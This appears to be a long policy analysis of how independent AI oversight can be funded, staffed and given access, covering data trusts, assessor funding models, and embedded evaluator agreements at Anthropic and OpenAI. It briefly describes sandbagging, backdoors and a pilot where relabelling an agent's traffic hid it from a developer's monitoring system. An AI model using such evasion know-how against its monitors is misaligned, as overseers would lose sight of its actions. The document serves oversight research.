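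Better support for involving affected communities comes from systems with a known use. *Co-Producing AI* cites studies in farming, logistics and clinical decision support in which frontline users improved a system's performance or found risks that its developers had missed. Groves describes how clinicians at one hospital defined the problem for Sepsis Watch, a tool for detecting a life-threatening reaction to infection, and how two nurses advised on the model.

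The reply therefore holds for finding faults, but not for the conflicts of interest that justify sharing power. A short-staffed group may not want much power over every system, but it needs to know which ones it can only comment on. Before an exercise starts, the developer should publish which decisions are open. Afterwards, it should explain what it rejected and why, which OpenAI did reasonably well.

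### Leverage through data and ownership

Communities would depend less on a developer's goodwill if they controlled something the developer needed. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national public trust for training data. It would collect text and images from the internet, add data from users and paid annotators, and license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money could support artists and others whose work the models were trained on. The trust could also make outside audits a condition of the licence.

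The trust would have to check that developers who signed up used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks:

1. The trust hides secret pairs in the data, each consisting of an input and an unusual answer. A model that has learned from the data should give the secret answers, and other models should not.
2. The developer saves copies of the model during training, with a record of the data it used between them. The trust repeats selected stretches of the training and compares the results.
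3. The company that rents out the computers compares a digital fingerprint of the model on sale with that of the model the trust has checked.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether anyone can hide pairs that are reliable, undetectable and harmless to the model's performance. They also note that repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original, so the trust could repeat only a sample of it, and that the last check fails if a developer uses its own computers and shows nobody the final weights.

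I worry more about the trust's bargaining position than its mathematics. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping the internet is infeasible, so developers could keep collecting the same pages for free unless a government gave them a reason to stop. Developers can also replace some human writing with model-generated text, which is why Chan and colleagues wanted a trust early. The trust would collect work from all over the world, but its royalties would go to national funds, so a Kenyan novelist whose books helped train an American model would have no claim on an American trust.

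A small community with scarce data may have more leverage over developers than a nation with plentiful data. Groves describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, then wrote rules for its future use. A company that wants a good Māori speech model cannot easily find an equivalent online. In their journalism case, Suresh and colleagues imagine a union such as the NewsGuild using similar leverage by licensing its members' articles collectively and demanding that developers remove unlicensed copies.

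In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) would go further and remove the model from commercial control. In their hypothetical case, a non-profit foundation holds a model for teaching introductory science, and its charter forbids selling or transferring the model. The model has to follow a map of concepts that shows what pupils should understand first and which mistakes they tend to make. An Academic Committee looks after the core of the map. A Community Council, which represents users and the people who maintain local versions, helps govern those versions.

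Suppose teachers notice that pupils who understand energy as something an object has still cannot see why a system conserves it. They propose two steps in between, "energy transfer" and "system boundaries". Software checks that the change creates no contradictions, researchers compare it with what they know about learning, and some classes try it. If it works, it becomes part of the local version. The Academic Committee can then add it to the core, so that every pupil gets the new sequence.

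This process is attractive because a teacher can see exactly what changed and who approved it. But the community governs only the map, not the language model beneath it, so in Suresh and colleagues' terms it controls a subfloor. The committee decides on the core, and in the worked case pupils and parents propose nothing. Li and colleagues accept that deliberation would be slower than a company's decisions and that some disagreements would never end. They would let rival versions coexist, which suits disputes about how to teach energy but would not suit a dispute about whether a model should help with dangerous biology, because one permissive version could undo the protection the others provide.

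### Time, language and the right to speak

Most people who take part in these schemes have other work. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls demand a great deal of participants' time. A carer may have to pay somebody to cover for her while she sits in a meeting that a consultant attends on salary. Unpaid participation mainly selects people who can afford it, so organisers should pay for preparation as well as attendance, and cover childcare and travel. They should also check whether the payment would reduce anyone's welfare benefits, because that can leave a person on a low income worse off for having helped. The source of the money also affects the group's independence.

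Community groups need technical help from someone who does not work for the developer. A tenants' association can document 50 wrongful refusals, but it may need an engineer to tell whether they came from the model, the landlord's instructions or bad records. The engineer should be free to explain the findings to the association's members. If a confidentiality agreement stops a representative from discussing a finding with the people she represents, she is taking part only as an individual expert.

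OpenAI required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world from an exercise about products used worldwide. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that most of its ten teams had serious trouble recruiting people with little access to technology, and that some found online recruits more optimistic about AI than others. The people missing from the sample may therefore be the ones with the most complaints. Research on participation has a similar gap. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and half of his projects were in North America or Europe. He recommends translated forms, regional curators and pay for community reviewers. Discussions need translation as well as documents, or fluent English speakers will dominate the meetings.

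Funding an organisation does not necessarily give it the right to speak for a community. A charity for Asian-American immigrants may know a great deal about the older Cantonese speakers who use its clinic but very little about young Hmong speakers in another state. It helps to ask an organisation what it has a mandate for, since this can vary by decision. Members who trust a charity to criticise a transcription tool have not necessarily agreed to let it license recordings of their voices. The charity should ask them before doing so, and anyone who says no should be able to keep their own recordings out.

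The more often organisers consult a community, the sooner people stop answering, particularly if nothing changed the last time. But there is a reason to keep asking. According to The Decoder, many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion about AI changes often. Sharing work across a field reduces the load, because a hospital can start from what patients' groups have already decided and ask its own patients only about local matters. An oversight body could also keep a public file of what each community has said and what came of it, and require developers to read it before they ask for another meeting.

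## Paying for oversight without depending on the companies

A patients' group that reviews a transcription tool needs money for interpreters, childcare and perhaps an engineer. A body that tests frontier models needs far more, largely because it hires from the same small pool of people as the developers. AVERI, an institute that argues for outside audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). That is about $464,000 per employee per year, including overheads, and AVERI mostly studies audits rather than doing them.

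Anyone who supplies this money could also stop supplying it, which gives them influence even if they never mention it.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | How the arrangement tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the assessed company | The company, by hiring someone else | Assessors compete to be lenient |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | Risks that donors care less about go untested |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Each company, for its own share | Companies leave when findings hurt them |
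| Compulsory levy | The legislature, or whoever approves the budget | Companies lobby over the rate and the conditions |
| Taxes | The government of the day | Ministers cut the budget or redirect the work |

### When the client pays

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to several of Enron's transactions, Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's work. Enron went bankrupt that December.

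Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency refused to give its top rating, AAA, the bank could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on the ratings because they could not inspect the loans themselves. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The banks' payments were one cause of the mistaken ratings, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

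An older change in who paid credit rating agencies gives better evidence of how payment affects ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

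Koivula and Tlaie also say that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards management. In one supporting experiment, described by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2002, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party. No real fee was at stake, so auditors may favour a client without noticing.

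Studies of real fees are less consistent. In 2002, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation outweighs the fees. The evidence as a whole therefore does not support calling this bias systematic. But AI evaluators work with vaguer standards than accountants do and have less reason to fear a lawsuit, so they have fewer protections against it.

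Some non-profits that evaluate AI charge companies anyway. The research charity FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private actors, and gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. That reason is fair, since donors would otherwise pay for tests that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* puts earned revenue at about 20 per cent of Transluce's funding and describes a plan to expand it into a sustainable business.

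Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors' fees not depend on the result, that assessors keep a register of conflicts of interest, and that their staff wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. They also recommend limits on what else auditors can sell to the company, which would have removed much of what Andersen stood to lose. Under these rules, a company could still choose a more lenient assessor next time.

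### What donors pay for

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". METR, a charity that tests frontier models, has handled this problem better than most. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of large donors brought together by the conference organiser TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). METR reportedly received $13.6 million in contributions that year. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still seeking around $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026. It then reportedly secured about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

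METR's annual income may have grown less than fivefold, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, whereas the 2024 figure covers a single year. But METR can now plan further ahead and make better offers to researchers who might otherwise work for a developer. Barnes, METR's founder, has described competition for staff as the main limit on its growth.

METR has also become stricter about whose donations it accepts. Barnes once said that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction, which removes the concern about employees who hold shares in these companies. AVERI still accepts gifts from current and former employees below executive level. Brundage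 writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor provides a majority of its money, though one could still provide 49 per cent.

A ban on gifts from employees does not cover investors. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and money from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is Dustin Moskovitz. All three men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn and Moskovitz were paying for research on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and there is no public evidence that any of the three has influenced a finding. Still, readers of METR's reports on Anthropic should know that a report that hurt the company could cost these investors money.

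AVERI also takes money from Fathom, which would be embarrassed if AVERI's research found that licensed verifiers worked badly.

Developers also contribute in kind. METR uses its free access to their models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free credits. If a developer withdrew this help, an evaluator might have to drop an experiment or pay the public price for the same use. Law can reduce this dependence, because a developer that has to provide access cannot easily use it as a favour. Kahn notes that the EU's code of practice says developers of models posing systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access for testing.

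Philanthropy has paid for work that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project on how AI models manipulate people. The project supplies the EU's AI Office with measures it can use to enforce the AI Act. A second grant supports similar work by FAR.AI. These grants help enforce a law that might otherwise go partly untested, but they also let a private donor influence which part regulators can enforce first.

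### The squeeze on civil society

Community bodies and rights groups have much less money. The European AI & Society Fund announced in *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone* that eleven funders have given just over half of a €10 million target for civil society work on AI. METR's reported commitments are more than ten times the amount raised so far, and METR is a single organisation. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that technology companies spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions.

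Some other sources of money have shrunk. When the United States dismantled its foreign aid agency in 2025, digital rights groups in poorer countries lost grants that European foundations could not replace. The political climate has also made the remaining money less effective. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue that governments have retreated from regulating AI and left civil society advocates isolated. They say companies and governments dominate discussions of technical standards partly because of their "uniquely deep resources".

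Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for that report. The report's criticism of commercial dominance is a good sign that Google did not dictate the conclusions, though outsiders cannot tell whether its authors softened anything. Accepting such a grant is a harder choice for a small group than for an established research centre, because the small group may have no other income when the grant comes up for renewal.

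On a multi-stakeholder body, the technical members may have paid staff while the community members rely on volunteers. California's utilities regulator has a partial remedy for this kind of imbalance. When a consumer group contributes substantially to a decision, such as one about electricity prices, the regulator can order the utility to pay the group's reasonable costs. The utility has no say in which group takes part. But the money usually comes after the decision, so a group with no savings may be unable to start. An AI oversight body that copied the scheme should pay part of the costs in advance.

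### A voluntary fund

Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a pooled fund, which they call the AI Assessment Fund, would work roughly as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, brings the founding companies together and supplies the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
2. Each company pays in 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $1 in every $2,000. Philanthropists can add to the fund.
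3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with input from industry and civil society. This should also ease the worry that competitors might use the fund to collude.
4. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor, for example by asking for experience in probing models for faults and good security. It also approves methods, and updates them as the technology changes.
5. The fund chooses and pays the assessors. Assessors that work with a single company have to rotate after a set period.
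6. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The arithmetic is right, given their spending figures. They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, and 0.05 per cent of that is $9.5 million to $50 million per company. They compare this with the average fee that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, pay for a financial audit.

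Spending has since risen sharply. In early 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. At the same rate, Amazon would owe $100 million, Alphabet about $90 million and Meta around $63 million. These three alone would pay about $250 million a year, roughly three and a half times METR's reported commitments.

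That total is too high, because the proposed rate applies only to spending on general-purpose AI, while these forecasts cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. The companies would have to decide how much of each data centre counts as general-purpose AI spending, and they would have a reason to choose a low figure.

A levy on capital spending also misses developers that rent their computers. A developer that spends $20 billion a year on rented computing could owe very little, while the cloud company that owns the machines would pay instead. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely heavily on rented computing. It would be fairer to base the levy on what a company spends on computing for AI, whether owned or rented, with a rule against charging twice for the same machines.

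A bigger problem is that companies can leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection associations, which grew out of a group that more than 20 businessmen founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. Those businessmen had a strong reason to keep paying, since a faulty boiler could destroy its owner's factory. But much of the harm from a foundation model falls on people who never dealt with its developer. A developer that expected a bad report could save tens of millions of dollars by leaving. A voluntary fund could also do little to sanction a developer for retaliating against an assessor.

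Companies would be slower to leave if leaving cost them money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer substantially lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, and that liability law should make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Without these incentives, founders could at least require each company to sign up for five years and pay a year in advance.

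### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would oblige companies to pay for verification in advance. The state could pursue companies that didn't pay. A fund administrator would collect the money, and neither companies nor verifiers could help run the fund. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

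The fee would depend on how much work a company's models were likely to create, including how often they changed and what access the evaluators needed. Smaller firms would pay less, as smaller clothing brands do under the International Accord on factory safety. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- *Core verification* pays for the evaluations themselves.
- *The protected reserve* pays for repeating doubtful work, responding to incidents and retesting a system after repairs.
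- *Shared methods and new entrants* provides open, time-limited grants for training, reusable methods and tests of evaluators' skill.
- *Public reporting* pays for compiling and publishing findings from many evaluations.
- *Administration and oversight* covers security, appeals, financial audits and the running of the fund.

The reserve may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat evaluation. If the first one misses a serious fault, the company has little reason to pay for another, and the evaluator has little desire to be proved wrong.

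None of the five accounts clearly covers paying community bodies for their time. An evaluator could include fees for local experts on its team in its bid, but a tenants' association that wanted to comment on the choice of tests, or question a finding, would have nowhere to apply for funding. A sixth account would fix this, as long as somebody other than the companies and evaluators chose who received the money.

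The administrator would invite bids for each evaluation. For a school tutoring program, for example, each verifier would submit a plan that set out what it wanted to find out, how it would test the tutor and what evidence it needed. An independently selected committee would first reject bidders that lacked the necessary expertise, staff or security, and only then compare prices. It would also consider each verifier's results in past quality reviews. If several were suitable, the committee could rotate the work among them. The company could object to a verifier only if it had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification.

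The administrator would pay the verifier in stages, for example on completion of data collection, on delivery of evidence that others could inspect, and on submission of the final assessment. Before paying, the administrator would check that certified evaluators had done the work and had followed their plan or explained any changes. It would not need to see the findings. A verifier would get no bonus for finding extra faults, since a bonus might encourage it to report trivial ones.

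The best evidence for paying auditors independently of the companies they audit comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

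The experiment tested all these changes together, so it cannot show how much the pooled payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure again than a model's tendency to deceive its users. Even so, the result supports spending generously on the protected reserve.

Kalkar and colleagues give no fee rate or estimate of the total cost, so legislators cannot yet judge whether the levy is affordable. They do point to older institutions that show how industry can pay for checks on itself.

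The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American companies, was created in the reforms that followed the Enron scandal. The law requires companies and brokers to fund it, and those that refuse face legal action. This protects the PCAOB from the companies but leaves it exposed to politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although that provision did not become law. Companies also still choose and pay their own auditors, so Kalkar and colleagues' plan is considerably more ambitious than the PCAOB, its model.

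The conditions attached to funding can matter as much as its source. Drug companies pay fees for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and Congress has to renew those fees every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates goals with the industry, including deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A levy on AI developers should therefore be permanent, and companies should not be able to bargain for faster evaluations in return for paying it.

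The Health Effects Institute studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's car makers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors. In 2000, the institute published its reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry had questioned the original findings, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. Because the institute's sponsors had opposing interests, critics could hardly dismiss the result as the work of a regulator. An AI body could gain similar credibility by combining a levy on developers with public money, provided that neither side could choose the reviewers.

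### Paying from taxes

Tax money gives companies the least direct influence, but it makes the public pay to check products that the companies profit from. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid this burden. They also warn that government bodies can face political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on salaries. Salary limits make it harder for a public laboratory to compete for staff with developers and well-funded charities.

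Tax funding has an advantage outside the countries where frontier developers are based. Kenya might find it hard to collect a levy from an American developer with no office in Nairobi, but it could pay a local university to test how well the developer's models work in Swahili. A government can also be one of several funders of a charity. METR, for example, has support from the UK's AI Security Institute and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A charity that relied mainly on such contracts would find it awkward to criticise the government that awarded them. Criticism would be less risky if the charity had a grant for several years and the government had to publish a reason for ending it early.

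### What an outsider can check

The most useful figure is the share of income that comes from each funder. American charities must file public tax returns, but the public versions don't usually name donors, so outsiders depend on voluntary disclosure. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, sets a good example in *Support us*, which lists gifts by donor, date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch also names its paying clients, including xAI, which paid for model evaluations in 2025.

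Epoch learned the importance of disclosure from its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The score may have been sound, but the late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt it.

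Funding percentages can mislead when several funders pass on one person's money. A charity might report that no funder gives more than 20 per cent of its funding, while three of its funders depend on the same billionaire. It should therefore trace large gifts to the original donor where it can, and say whether that donor owns a stake in an AI company. It should also estimate what its free use of models would have cost at public prices, because without that figure a charity that takes no money from developers can look more independent than it is.

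The contract should show who selects the assessor. An outsider can ask whether the developer chose the assessor, approved the choice or could only object for stated reasons, and how often the developer has rejected a candidate. For a pooled fund, anyone can compare listed companies' contributions with their published capital spending, though only the companies know how much of that spending went on AI. For a levy, an outsider can check whether the rate is written into law and whether the records of any negotiations with the industry are public.

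Finally, an overseer should publish how much notice its largest funder must give before stopping payment, and how long its reserves would last afterwards. If the funder can leave without notice and the reserves would last two months, the directors will consider that when deciding whether to publish a damaging report. With 18 months of reserves, they could publish it and still have time to find another funder.

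## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

Even an assessor with its own funding depends on the developer for access to almost everything it wants to examine. Unless the law requires otherwise, a written agreement determines what the assessor may see, for how long and under what security, who settles disputes over refused requests, and who controls the published report. One bad clause can undermine the others, because an assessor that reads every internal log but cannot publish is working as a consultant, and the right to publish is of little use to one that has tested only the public chatbot.

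### What the assessor may see

Developers often promise "access" without specifying what it covers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between model access, information about the model, and time to work. It combines these into three access levels, each including the one before.

| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | What the developer explains | What the assessor can conclude |
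|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off filters | Its standing instructions, the risky topics in its training data, its safeguards | That the model has a dangerous ability, if a test brings it out |
| AL2 | Train it further on any data; see how probable it finds each word | Its settings in use; how the developer ran its own tests | Roughly how far the ability goes, and how safeguards hold up against a skilled attacker |
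| AL3 | Read and alter its internal signals | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports | With the most confidence available, that an ability is absent or that the model is not hiding one |

If an assessor with AL1 gets a model to produce a working attack on a bank's network, that shows the model can help somebody break in. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it can't. Three hundred failed attempts in a row rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a success rate above about 1 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about ten times. The assessor may also have failed because the prompts were poor.

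With AL2, the assessor can see the probability that the model gives to a short known answer, such as a password, instead of waiting for the model to produce it. The assessor can also train the model on hacking examples to see whether it already had a hidden ability. AL3 allows a search inside the network for signs that the model has the right answer but is giving a wrong one, which researchers call sandbagging. A clean result at AL3 means that people with the best available tools looked and found nothing, but it is not proof.

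One kind of access cannot always make up for another. An assessor could read the whole training dataset and still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) that might show up in the model's internal signals. Too little time limits the use of any kind of access, because an assessor with a week can seldom design a new test or rerun one that failed. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and longer for AL3. Anthropic, a leading developer, gave two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than a week, which is too short even for AL1, the lowest level.

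The evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights anybody can download. In January 2026, no developer appeared to have let outsiders try such methods on a closed model. That may be changing, since OpenAI agreed in November to let Goodfire analyse the internals of its models.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard from December 2025, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" but sets no access levels. Where relevant, an evaluator should also get the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the results of earlier internal tests and a list of known weaknesses. Tying access to the question being tested is sensible, since a test for rude answers needs far less access than a test for sandbagging. But the word "sufficient" gives the parties no benchmark for settling a disagreement. An agreement could name both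 the claim to be tested and the access level needed to draw a conclusion about it.

### Working inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for embedding assessors in developers' offices. It recommends that developers start now and give assessors the same access as staff who study similar risks.

Their best evidence that embedded work goes deep is a pilot in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the system. The fault was in the monitoring system, so nobody testing the model over the internet could have found it. Another bug had left some agents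 unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of hearing about it.

The other advantage is continuity. Developers change their agents' tools, permissions and monitoring so often that a report can be out of date within weeks. Someone who stays can check that a repair still works after the next change and start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they planned two days on site but needed six, and they still could not query the model involved.

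Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access over visits of a fixed or flexible length. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after an incident or a major change. They are less supportive of unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, because a developer needs time to arrange vetting and supervision. A team with continuous access also largely removes the need for such visits.

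Embedding assessors at a developer makes them dependent on it, because the developer provides their desks, laptops and permissions and can withdraw all of them. Long contact also tends to make assessors sympathetic to the developer. American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, but the law put them there and the company can't remove them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating embedded staff, making them wait before they join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues outside the building check their findings. Rotation gives up some of the continuity that justified embedding, so the outside check seems the better safeguard.

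A more serious objection is that the developer can choose the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. An assessor who only checks claims will not investigate a risk about which the developer has made no claim. At a workshop covered by Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". If outsiders only do the grading, companies still write the tests. Embedding also takes scarce experts away from other work, so a developer that hosts many assessors on narrow questions could leave nobody free to ask broader ones.

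The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter deals mainly with evaluators' dependence on developers. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no payment that depends on the result. These conditions would exclude an evaluator paid to reach a favourable result, but would still let the developer choose the questions an honest evaluator investigates. A multi-stakeholder body could prevent this by approving the list of questions before the evaluators start work at the developer.

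### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-level access in September 2026, and by early October they were negotiating over who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October to protect their trade secrets. The story relied on unnamed sources, and both companies disputed its account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent,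 which comes close to a veto if the company also decides what is confidential.

On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

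News reports differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. NDTV says these are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can redact them from a report, which would mean METR could at least take them into account. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* agrees with NDTV but adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic is worried because METR also works with its competitors. For the same reason, METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

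METR is in the highest of three tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. One in the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This may be a reasonable way to build trust, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to write a first report that Anthropic likes. An outside body could remove that incentive by deciding which evaluators move up a tier, based on their competence and security.

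OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

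Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so its agreement is the easiest to set beside METR's at Anthropic.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, under a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months |
| Questions | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names |
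| Withholding | Customer data, privileged material and, usually, architecture | Whatever is infeasible, insecure or valuable intellectual property to share, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but limits on using what staff say |
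| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can ask for one |

The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, include an unusual clause about conversations. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it also makes employees' most candid remarks the hardest to use. OpenAI's own announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes its right to ask for a delay.

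Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also carries OpenAI's reply that no standards exist for embedded work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi thinks the arrangement plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's promise of employee-like access. That seems right, because access limited to approved colleagues, four topics and four months is not much like an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

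### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is of little use if they fear the consequences of talking. About six weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

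Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what their agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang telling former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

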